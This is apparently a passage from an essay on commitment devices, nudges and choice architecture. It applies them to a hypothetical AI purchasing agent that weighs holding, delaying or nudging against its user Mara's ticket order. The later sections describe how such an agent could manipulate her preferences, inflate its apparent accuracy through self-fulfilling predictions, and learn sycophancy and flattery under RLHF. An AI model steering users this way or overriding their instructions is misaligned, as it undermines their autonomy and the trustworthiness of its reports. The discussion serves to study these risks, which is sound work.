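Economists have tested how many people accept restrictions on their later choices and whether the restrictions help. Ashraf and colleagues offered 710 of the clients they had surveyed a savings account called SEED, for "Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits". Clients chose a target date or amount and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so clients had no financial reason to accept the restriction, but 202 of the 710 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, though the evidence for this is only moderately strong.

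After a year, clients offered SEED had added an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more to their savings than a control group, or about four-fifths of their starting balance. The bank visited a third group to encourage them to save in ordinary accounts. The SEED group's average gain over that group was not statistically significant, so encouragement may explain some of the benefit. But clients offered SEED were more likely to increase their savings at all than those who only had the visit.

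Half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within a year. The others could not get their money back without reaching the target or proving an emergency, such as a hospital stay or a death in the family. This is a good argument for giving any rule an end date. Among clients who had chosen a date instead, 110 accounts matured during the year, and all but one of the holders left their money in. They may have been pleased with the restriction, but inertia could also explain this, and many of the accounts held only about $2.

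In a 2,000-person experiment by Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), the same bank offered smokers a stricter contract called CARES. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed.

Giné and colleagues tested people again at 12 months, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered CARES were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of roughly a third. The contract seems to have helped some people even after it ended, but 66% of those who signed failed to quit. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* also notes that the money at stake may not explain the whole effect, because bank staff visited some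 clients often to collect deposits.

Another group of smokers received wallet-sized pictures of diseased lungs and similar warnings, but these had no significant effect. A year later, fewer than half of those interviewed remembered the cards and knew where they were. Reminders from Mara's agent might also achieve little, although the agent could at least show her one at the moment she orders.

John's experiment gives more reason to worry about people who choose the wrong commitment. It offered half of 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty they chose themselves if they stopped. Of those offered the account, 27% signed up. Average savings among everyone offered it rose by 429 pesos relative to a control group, about three times the effect of an account like SEED. Yet 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid a penalty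 of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after opening, which means few of these people had saved anything extra.

John suggests that many people chose penalties too small to change their behaviour because they underestimated their own present bias. Suppose Mara believes her β is 0.65 when it is 0.6, and agrees to pay a penalty of 5 later if she buys tickets. She expects the purchase to be worth 100 − 0.65 × 155, or −0.75, so she thinks she will resist. When the night comes, it is worth 100 − 0.6 × 155, or 7, so she buys the tickets and owes the penalty. Only a penalty of more than about 17 would have stopped her.

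A rule that makes the agent wait avoids this failure, because Mara pays no penalty and the agent applies the wait even if she has misjudged herself. She could still set the trigger so low that the rule delays her every week. In John's data, people who seemed more aware of their own bias were less likely to sign up, so a user's eagerness for a strict rule is poor evidence that it suits her. In all three experiments, most people declined the commitment, which is a reason for a provider to offer such rules but leave them off by default.

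### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

Self-binding directives in psychiatry are a closer parallel to an agent that holds back a later order. In such a directive, a person asks clinicians to overrule any refusal of treatment she makes during a future episode of severe illness. People also call these directives Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens.

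In a UK survey reported in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), 719 of the 932 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder (77%) thought self-binding directives were a good idea. Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons 565 people gave, of whom 82% endorsed the directives and 12% rejected them. Among those in favour, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that a directive "gives back the power to me".

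Opponents mostly doubted that a past decision would fit a later situation, or that illness makes a person's choices invalid. One worried, "I may have changed my mind about things and not updated the original plan". Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Of those who rejected directives, 40% argued that their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell.

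The response rate was only 5.61%, and the survey went to a charity's mailing list, so the 77% may not hold for people with bipolar disorder in general. According to *Why have I not been told about this?*, which reports the original survey, respondents who had experienced compulsory treatment and those who trusted mental health services were more interested in binding themselves. Similarly, people who distrust their AI agent's provider may not want such rules, even if they often regret their purchases.

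Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, though very few people have completed one. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven service users who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One service user valued hers because it let clinicians act before she became a danger, a threshold she never reached. The policy expert said that having a directive was enough for some people to continue treatment voluntarily. Interviewees' practical worries included how to decide when a directive takes effect and whether anyone keeps it up to date. Van Melle and colleagues found the service users through their clinicians, which may have favoured people on good terms with those clinicians.

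These findings support clear triggers and regular review, but they don't show that Mara would want her agent to overrule her. Most of Gergel's respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once illness had impaired their ability to decide, whereas Mara is excited about a concert and still has that ability.

### Dworkin, Dresser and advance directives in dementia

Dementia is the hardest test of whether a person's earlier instructions should still be followed, because the person who wrote them will never recover enough to confirm them. The best-known case concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness, or even asking doctors to end her life.

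Dworkin thinks the document should prevail. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, from critical interests, which concern the relationships, projects and values that give a life its shape. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains that, in his view, a person who can no longer see her life as a whole still has critical interests, and others should judge them as she did when she could. Because these interests matter more to her well-being than passing pleasures, following her earlier wishes serves her best. Dworkin also bases the document's authority on respect for her autonomy. We let people smoke even when they know it harms them, so he thinks our respect for people's choices can't depend only on how well those choices turn out.

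Rebecca Dresser argues for judging Margo's interests as they are now. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* reports her objection that values such as privacy and dignity, which matter greatly to most competent people, may no longer affect the well-being of someone with severe dementia. Withholding treatment from a contented woman to honor those values could seriously harm her. Dworkin can reply that Margo cared about more than contentment, but she would still lose years of a life she now enjoys.

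Some philosophers go further and say that dementia can create a new person, and that the earlier person has no right to bind the new one. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* finds it unlikely that dementia gives people new values, and cites the view that it destroys their old ones instead. If so, Margo has no new plan for her life that conflicts with the old one. But Dresser's objection still applies, because Margo can enjoy her days without a plan for them.

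Dutch courts considered the question in a criminal case. A doctor in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had requested euthanasia in writing. Prosecutors accused the doctor of murder, arguing that she should have done more to establish what the patient wanted. Newser's *Dutch Court Clears Way for Euthanasia in Dementia Cases* reports that they also saw signs that the woman might have changed her mind. A court acquitted the doctor in September 2019. *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020) reports that the case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, without further consequences for the doctor.

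On 21 April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia even if the patient can no longer confirm it. The court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) adds that the case must still meet every legal requirement, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. *Dutch court approves euthanasia for people with dementia* (2020), by the campaign group Alliance VITA, quotes a passage from the ruling that says a patient's present conduct or remarks may show that her condition isn't the one she described.

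The ruling accepts Dworkin's claim that an earlier request can keep its authority, but it also makes the patient's present condition decisive, as Dresser would want. A happy Margo would not qualify for euthanasia, whatever she had signed, because she would not be suffering unbearably.

Dworkin's argument does little to justify Mara's agent in holding her to January's goal. He defers to the earlier Margo because the later one can't judge her life as a whole. Mara can still judge hers on Friday night, and her friendships may be as much a part of it as her savings. She could also tell the agent that she had never imagined a last tour when she wrote her rule. Under the rule, the agent would still wait until 9 am, and the tickets might sell out. Mara accepted that risk in January, and unlike Margo, she can drop the rule the next morning.

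## Defaults and nudges as a middle course

Most people in the commitment experiments turned the offer down, so suppose Mara never writes a rule about late-night orders. Her agent will still influence what she buys, because when it presents the weekend to her, it has to put one ticket at the top of the list, decide whether to include the hotel in the price, and either mention the savings goal or leave it out. Economists use the term "choice architecture" for the order, defaults, framing and timing of the options people are shown.

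The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that since options must be arranged in some way, designers should choose an arrangement that leaves people better off, "as judged by themselves", and should keep every other option easy to take. They call this approach libertarian paternalism and each such intervention a nudge. For example, an employer nudges its staff by enrolling them in a pension plan that they can leave by ticking a box. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, contrasts libertarian paternalists with coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans, and with antipaternalists.

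The approach suits an agent with a 70% estimate, which is too weak to justify refusing but awkward to ignore. A nudge lets the agent use the estimate while leaving the decision to Mara.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, doubts that nudges are unavoidable just because arrangements are. No planner chose the layout of many old cities, and a list of tickets can have an order that nobody picked to steer the buyer. Koralus adds that reliable framing effects are hard to find, so many choices come out about the same whatever the wording. Mara's agent could therefore sort the tickets by date. This reply is fair, because the agent can need some order without having to base it on her predicted verdict. But if the agent can predict how each order would affect her, sorting by date is also a decision about how much to influence her. The main advantage of sorting by date is that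 Mara can see how it works.

### An agent's tools in order of pressure

The agent has at least six ways to lean against Friday's order without refusing it.

| Tool | What the agent could do | What Mara must do to get the full weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | List the $380 Saturday plan above the $900 weekend | Scroll past one option |
| Framing | Describe the price as 90% of a month's savings | Read one sentence |
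| Reminder | Show the December target on the payment screen | Read one more line |
| Default | Hold the order unless she confirms it | Notice the request and tap |
| Delay | Hold the order until 9 am | Wait more than nine hours and risk a sell-out |
| Added effort | Make her retype her card number and give a reason | Spend several minutes on it |

Framing can strongly influence a decision even when every statement is true. An agent trying to get Mara to stop would quote the 90% and leave out the 7.5% of her whole target. Quoting both takes one more line. A reminder repeats a goal she set herself, so it puts little pressure on her unless the agent keeps sending it.

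A default is what happens if someone does nothing, but Mara has already told the agent to buy. If it holds the order until she confirms, she has to give her instruction twice before it takes effect. Defaults are powerful because people tend to leave them alone. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, cite a European comparison in which organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries where the law makes it automatic. Some of that gap may come from people who never considered the question. Koralus notes that someone who overlooks a default can regain her choice only by attending to it.

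A delay that Mara can't cut short is too costly to count as a nudge. Suppose she is certain, and right, that she wants the weekend. The first three tools take her a few seconds, and so does the default if she sees the request. But a compulsory delay carries a 40% chance that the tickets sell out, which would lose her $500. That is an average loss of $200, and she would pay another $60 to avoid the annoyance, so the delay costs her $260 on average.

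If the agent adds a "buy now" button, the delay becomes a default she can override with one tap. If the venue has thousands of seats left, even a compulsory wait costs her only the $60. How much the delay restricts her depends on ticket availability as well as the tool's design, so the agent has to check each time.

Retyping a card number takes a minute or two, which is a small burden for someone spending $900. But Mara learns nothing about the purchase by doing it. The retyping works by making her give up, and she will give up sooner when she is tired, whether or not the weekend is a good idea.

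### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, extends the argument to AI systems that he calls choice engines. He wants them to help consumers who lack information or have behavioural biases. Such consumers harm their future selves, and he calls these harms internalities. If Mara is short of money in December because she misjudged a purchase in October, that shortage is an internality. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants choice engines to leave consumers a great deal of freedom and to adapt to each of them.

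In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein suggests that the law might authorize or even require choice engines, and says they can preserve autonomy while helping people overcome their biases. They might also take account of harm to others, and might "nudge or require" consumers to do so. A requirement would go beyond libertarian paternalism, but it would not affect Mara, whose concert harms nobody else. *Liberal AI* (2026) adds that choice engines can respect dignity as well as autonomy. It starts from Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because individuals know things that outsiders don't.

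Sunstein grants that choice engines carry serious risks. Ignorant or self-interested companies could use them to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct. The engines might also have biases, including some that nobody has seen in humans, and they might deceive or manipulate people. He therefore calls for legal safeguards. In *Liberal AI*, he writes that illiberal AI is already in use.

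A choice engine for Mara might include the hotel in the price, show what the weekend would do to her savings, and find the Saturday plan, while still letting her buy the full weekend. She would want most of this information whatever she decided. The engine starts to steer her when it ranks the plans or sets a default.

### Nudges fitted to one person

Hrnjic and Tomczak (2019), in *Machine learning and behavioral economics for personalized choice architecture*, describe how a system could choose a different nudge for each person. It would learn from records of people's traits, the nudges they received and whether those nudges worked. For a new person, it would estimate each nudge's chance of working and select the one most likely to work. Doing nothing is one of the options, and designers could set a minimum chance below which the system leaves people alone. Hrnjic and Tomczak present the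 design without testing it in a trial.

Suppose Mara's agent finds that showing her savings balance stops one in ten of her late-night orders, while telling her that her sister would worry stops four in ten. The agent would pick the message about her sister, even though the balance tells Mara more about the purchase. A nudge fitted to her weak points may be hard to resist, and Koralus fears that such steering could become "autocomplete for life". It is also hard for others to criticize, because only Mara sees her agent's message, whereas anyone in a shop can see that the fruit is at eye level.

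One reply is that nudges have limited power over people who don't already want the outcome. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility depends on this existing preference, not on whether they were told about the nudge. This would protect someone who had no wish to save from being nudged into saving. But Mara wants both the savings and the concert, so an agent could nudge her either way, and one controlled by a ticket seller would nudge her towards the concert.

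The same finding suggests that disclosure would not protect Mara much. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, mentions a study of end-of-life care in which telling people about a default, and that someone had chosen it to influence them, had essentially no effect on what they did. Sunstein thinks this suggests that people are comfortable with defaults, but they may also have been unable to resist the influence. A stronger safeguard would be to limit the agent to facts that Mara would want to know anyway, and to judge each message by whether she is glad of it a week later.

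### Whose judgment the standard means

The standard "as judged by themselves" is clear when a person's judgments agree. Mara's January goal conflicts with her Friday order, so the agent can cite one or the other to justify nudging her either way.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay responding to *Liberal AI*, objects that the engine has to settle such conflicts itself. According to the essay, Sunstein's standard is what people would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". To apply it, the engine must decide whether a wish reflects a bias or a real preference, so it sets the standard that it then helps people meet. Idealized selves raised the same problem earlier, and using a gentle method doesn't solve it.

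Defenders of nudging can answer that many nudges don't depend on resolving the conflict. Mara would never want to pay $200 extra for the same seats, and she would always want to know that the price leaves out the hotel. She could also resolve the conflict for the agent, as she did when she told it to go by what she thinks the next morning. Without such guidance, a nudge towards saving favours one side of the conflict. It is still better than a refusal because Mara can overrule a mistaken nudge with one tap, but it loses this advantage if overruling it becomes difficult.

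### Losing practice at choosing

The Cosmos Institute essay argues that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. It quotes Mill's claim that people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, "are improved only by being used". A woman who buys the car an engine recommends may get a better one than she would have found on her own, but she hasn't weighed the alternatives or asked herself what she cares about. Doing this once hardly matters, but if she does it for every important choice over ten years, she may no longer have the judgment to know when to opt out, even though she still can. The essay also warns that she may come to want whatever the engine recommends.

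As evidence, the essay cites an experiment in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems and 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. This suggests that help can replace learning. But unlike the students, who had to take an exam alone, Mara may never have to choose without her agent. Their task also had right answers, so the result is weak evidence about how people learn what they want.

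People already hand over many decisions and are often better off for it. Sunstein's examples include couples in which one partner manages the money or plans the vacations. Mara might gladly lose her skill at comparing phone contracts and spend the time on something else. She has more reason to keep practicing how to weigh money against friends, because she will face that decision all her life. Koralus wants AI systems to help with such decisions by asking open questions. If the agent asked what she most wanted from the weekend, she might realize that it was one evening with her friends, and come to the Saturday plan herself. But she might be too tired for such a conversation at 11.40 pm.

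### When asking is paternalistic

A designer who dislikes steering could make the agent ask Mara about everything, but Sunstein argues that requiring people to choose may also be paternalistic, because some people choose not to choose. They may be busy, expect to make mistakes, find the subject painful, or want to avoid regretting their own decision. An institution that makes them choose because it thinks choosing is good for them puts its judgment above theirs. Sunstein doesn't think this is always wrong, since people sometimes need to learn or to form preferences. He also thinks some decisions, such as whom to marry, may be too central to a person's life to hand over.

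Sunstein recommends what he calls simplified active choosing, in which people can either decide for themselves or accept a default. Mara's agent could ask, "Do you want to pick the hotel, or shall I take the cheapest one near the venue?" This leaves her free to delegate, although he admits that someone who didn't want to be asked at all would find even this question a burden. The agent would also need a default in case she doesn't answer.

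His objection applies better to the hotel than to the tickets. Mara hasn't said where she wants to stay and may not care, but she has already said she wants the tickets, so asking her to choose again reopens that decision.

### How much nudges change behaviour

Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications, covering about two million people. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the nudged and un-nudged groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. The average *d* was 0.43 in the corrected version of their paper. If the outcome follows a bell curve, the average nudged person would score higher than about 67% of un-nudged people. In the original version, they put the effect of defaults at 0.62, but also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

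Journals and researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments, which inflates averages of this kind. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several corrections for this bias.

| Kind of nudge | Similar tools for Mara's agent | Average *d* before correction | After correction (95% interval) |
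|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information | Framing | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Structure | Ordering, default, added effort | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance | Reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Any kind, in finance | | 0.23 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

At a *d* of 0.04, the average nudged person would score higher than only about 52% of people who weren't nudged. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for information and assistance, but the evidence on structure was inconclusive. The result for finance is especially discouraging for an agent that tries to protect Mara's savings. Finance was also the only subject area in which they found no evidence that some nudges work better than others.

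Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but they still expect defaults to have large and consistent effects. Tim Kaiser and colleagues later pooled earlier meta-analyses of nudges and other attempts to change behaviour, and got a corrected average of 0.063 (summarized in RePEc's *nep-nud*, 2025).

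Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that the corrections by Maier and Szaszi assume that true effects lie symmetrically around their average. That assumption implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire, though 91% of the observed effects were positive. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Without assuming symmetry, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a wide interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate excludes the negative results, so a designer can't use it to predict the effect of an untested nudge.

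The collection also mixes very different interventions. Its most extreme result, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served larger portions. According to Replication Index, everyone who finished the main course received the same score, which reduced the variation and inflated *d*. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Trials of the particular tool Mara's agent will use would be a better guide for its designers.

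Adding effort seems to be one of the more powerful tools. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.26 for interventions that make something harder, often called sludge, and 0.29 for those that make it easier. Interventions of either type that worked by changing the effort required had the largest average, 0.52. Adding effort may therefore be among the tools most likely to stop Mara's purchase, even though it gives her the least information about it.

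DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the publication problem by collecting every trial that two large American nudge units had run for government agencies. The 126 randomized trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised take-up of whatever the agency was promoting by 1.4 percentage points, or 8%, compared with 8.7 points, or 33.4%, in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which low statistical power made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

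The gap affects whether Mara's agent should interrupt her. The earlier calculation set the cost of a question at $20 and assumed it would prevent half of her mistaken purchases. Suppose instead that it stops 8.7 purchases in 100, all of which she would have regretted. Asking would then save her about $35 on average (0.087 × $400), so it would still be worthwhile. If the question stops only 1.4 in 100, it saves her less than $6, and the agent should buy the tickets without asking. A question about an order she has just placed may well work better than a government nudge aimed at strangers, but the agent would have to test that.

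### Recommendations that follow people's ideals

An agent can also steer people earlier, through its suggestions. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 6,488 participants. The researchers built systems that personalized recommendations in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or the preferences she ideally wanted to have. People whose recommendations followed their ideals clicked somewhat less, but were more likely to feel better off and to think they had spent their time well. They were also willing to pay more for the service, so a company might make up for the lost clicks through fees.

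This is some of the best evidence that software can serve people by following more than their immediate choices. But the benefits are self-reported, and people may feel better about suggestions simply because they match who they would like to be. The stakes are also lower than in Mara's case, since people lose nothing by ignoring a recommendation.

The result depends on which ideals the agent learns. If it asks Mara only about money, it will stop suggesting concerts. If it also asks about friends, it may suggest more concerts, but cheaper ones. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) proposes moving algorithms from "wants" towards "shoulds" by looking at behaviour over a longer period. Mara's agent could then give more weight to concerts she still talks about months later than to links she opens at midnight.

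### When the agent also acts

In most of these studies, people still had to act themselves after the nudge, such as by picking a meal or filling in a form. A personal agent can both propose a default and carry it out. If Mara doesn't notice the proposal, she may find out only when the tickets arrive in her inbox, after she has been charged.

Sunstein considered a similar possibility in 2014. Shops normally require active choosing, meaning that a customer who does nothing buys nothing. He imagined a bookseller who knows that a customer will want every new Stephen King novel and sends each one automatically. In his view, the strongest argument against such passive purchases may be that sellers can't predict wants reliably enough, so the practice might become acceptable if predictions improved. Mara's agent could probably reorder her toothpaste on this basis, since it will rarely be wrong and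 a mistake costs a few dollars. It couldn't act on a 70% prediction about a $900 weekend, whether the prediction was for or against it.

A decision to hold an order can also become final without anyone noticing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Mara puts her phone down before she sees the request to confirm, and a 40% chance that the tickets sell out. There is then a 12% chance that both happen and holding the order has the same effect as refusing it while she sleeps. If the agent buys by default instead, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that she misses the message and wakes up with a weekend she would reject. The refundable tickets, at $45 extra, would let her undo that.

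When we judge how easily she can opt out of a default, we should therefore include what it takes to reverse it once she notices it. By that standard, buying refundable tickets is the better default for Friday's order, even though the agent expects her to reject the weekend.

A default can also remove an option long before Mara needs it. Suppose the agent responded to her request for help with saving by moving $1,000 a month into an account that requires 30 days' notice for withdrawals. It told her in February, but she didn't read the message. On Friday night, the agent doesn't block her payment, but the payment fails because she can't withdraw the money in time. Checking whether she could easily opt out on the payment screen would have missed this problem.

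Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, where a person faces a life-changing decision and makes it her own, and drifting, where she ends up somewhere through inertia. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting, even when people have plenty of options and nobody forces them. A single concert is too small a decision for this distinction to apply, but after a year of automatic transfers and held orders, Mara might be living much more frugally than she ever decided to. She might like that life, as Ji allows, without ever having chosen it. The agent could ask her once or twice a year whether she wants to live this way. The case for making her choose is stronger here than it was for the hotel.

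## How an agent can change the reflection it predicts

If the agent asks Mara once a year whether she wants to live so frugally, her answer will be weaker evidence than it seems. The agent will have helped to produce that answer by holding her orders, choosing which concerts she hears about and reminding her of the $12,000. A change in what a principal wants is called an induced preference shift if the agent caused it. Such shifts are a particular problem for an agent that follows reflective wishes, because its only evidence about Mara's idealized self comes from the actual Mara, whom it affects every day.

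The agent can change her judgment of the concert weekend in at least four ways. It can tell her what it predicts, select what she reads while she thinks, let an option expire before she has finished thinking, or adapt its behavior to whatever she approved of afterwards. It can do any of these without intending to manipulate her.

### Telling her the prediction

Suppose that on 100 nights the agent predicts Mara will reject a purchase the next morning. If it kept quiet, it would be right 70 times. But it tells her each time that she will probably regret the purchase. The warning makes her doubt half of the 30 purchases she would otherwise have endorsed, and she rejects those too. The agent's measured accuracy rises to 85%, although it has learned nothing about her.

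Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as examples. The agent's predictions about Mara would be self-negating if she resented the warning and went ahead with 14 of the 70 purchases she would otherwise have rejected. With no other changes, accuracy would fall to 56%, though the agent's model of her would be just as good as before.

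Sometimes the point of a prediction is to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. If the agent warns Mara that she will regret the weekend, and so she doesn't buy it, she never regrets it, and a simple score would count the warning as a mistake. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a potentially "paradoxical notion" when predictions determine what people do.

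The problem can grow when the agent learns from the results. It announced a 70% chance that Mara would reject each purchase, and she rejected 85% of them, so it now announces 85%. If every extra ten points of announced confidence lead her to reject another three purchases in 100, she then rejects about 90, the agent raises its figure again, and the process settles at about 91%. The agent is then perfectly calibrated, because she rejects 91% of the purchases when it announces 91%, although she would still reject only 70% without the announcements.

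In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts generally can't be accurate because they can defeat themselves. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and others proved that a forecast can influence events and still match them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, however people respond to them, using a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. But the paper also proves that these forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

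Suppose Mara is so suggestible that she rejects whatever percentage of her purchases the agent announces, choosing them at random. An agent that always announces 50% is calibrated, because she rejects half, but it can't predict which half. An agent that always announces 100% is calibrated and also perfectly accurate, because its announcements make her reject everything. A designer who rewards accuracy would choose the second agent.

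Perdomo's result assumes that predictions change outcomes but not the data used to make the predictions. A personal agent soon breaks this assumption, because each purchase Mara rejects enters the record the agent uses for its next prediction. Perdomo also warns that someone who sees only the outcomes may mistake a forecaster's influence on those outcomes for skill. This is another reason to collect some of Mara's verdicts before she hears the prediction.

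### Selecting what she reads and what she can still buy

On Saturday morning, Mara asks the agent to summarize her messages. Suppose she rejects 80% of purchases when the summary opens with her bank balance and 50% when it opens with her friends' plans. If the agent has predicted that she will reject a purchase, and its training rewards correct predictions, it will learn to open with the balance, even if it doesn't understand why this works.

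Mara may not notice what the summary leaves out, because its purpose is to save her from looking. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses an assistant that tells its user when to leave for her next meeting, so she no longer has to open her email to find the address. The paper acknowledges that this could spare her many distractions, but argues that an assistant acting on her behalf is part of the context in which she acts. If Mara had opened her email for an address, she might have seen a friend's message about the band. The argument is philosophical and does not measure how much such encounters matter, but it identifies a form of influence that a check for false statements would miss.

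The agent can also affect Mara's verdict by waiting. Suppose it holds 100 ticket orders overnight and 40 of the events sell out. Had tickets still been available, she would have rejected 28 of those 40 orders and endorsed the other 12. If she now tells herself that she never much wanted to go to six of the 12 events, the agent records 34 rejections out of 40. This rate is again 85%, which makes holding orders look successful.

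*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like options more after choosing them and less after rejecting them, though it notes that other work disputes this. Mara didn't reject the sold-out concerts, so the effect might be weaker for her. Still, what she says about an option after it is gone is poor evidence of what she would have said while it was still available.

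### Learning from approval afterwards

Companies often train language models on people's ratings of finished answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without special precautions, this can reward a model for winning approval by any means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information. This would explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

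They apply the same reasoning to Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse to give her unhealthy food. During training, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It ends up supporting her unhealthy diet, and she really is satisfied. The assistant doesn't need to be given the aim of changing her mind for this to happen, because its only target is her satisfaction.

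Mara's agent could learn to congratulate her on her discipline whenever it refuses a purchase, and on her spontaneity whenever it buys one. Either message might raise her ratings without improving the decision. Asking for her rating later would correct some errors, as it did in the diary study of chatbot conversations. But a delay doesn't help if the agent has changed what she wants, because she will judge the purchase by her new preferences.

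An agent can learn this kind of influence even if it never plans beyond its next action. Carroll and colleagues consider a video service that picks each recommendation by predicting how long the user's whole session will last, as YouTube did in 2016. They prove that if the service keeps retraining on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually behave like a system that plans many steps ahead, though they grant that real services are messier than the proof assumes. A designer who wants a short-sighted agent has to check what its target measures as well as how far ahead the agent plans.

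### Defending answers one never gave

Even if Mara explains in detail why she rejected the weekend, experiments on choice blindness give reason to doubt that her explanation shows the verdict is her own. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice, and some participants gave reasons for choosing the face they had turned down.

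The effect extends to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a paper survey that secretly reversed some of the answers people had just given. Each participant faced two reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of their original position.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed people during a Swedish election campaign on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They altered people's answers to fit the opposing camp, then asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about survey answers could make people see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to competing candidates. The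 paper suggests that participants inferred their reasons from what seemed to be their own answers.

Altering a person's answer can also affect what they later report remembering. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The experimenters altered some of the answers and discussed them with the volunteers, who then filled in a second questionnaire. Those who had accepted and justified an altered answer later changed what they said they remembered.

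*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* tested whether participants failed to object because they tended to comply with social demands, and found no support for this explanation. The Argentine results in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* are a stronger reason for caution. Voting intentions did not change, and people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so they seem to have kept some trace of what they originally thought.

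Mara's agent could do something similar by accident. Suppose she said in January that she would like to save but didn't want to miss seeing her friends, and the agent stored this as "wants to cut back on going out". When it reads the note back to her in October, she may accept it and explain why she wanted to go out less. The agent would then have a fresh statement in her own words to support its mistake. It should therefore keep her original words and show her those instead of its summary. These experiments used deliberate trickery, usually minutes after people had answered, so they don't show how often she would accept a nine-month-old error. She might remember less of what she said, but she would also have had more time to form a settled view.

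### A model of changing preferences

The usual mathematical model of an AI agent gives it one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a set of reward functions that can change as the agent acts. At each step, the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a cognitive state *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects her judgments. The agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next *s* and *θ*.

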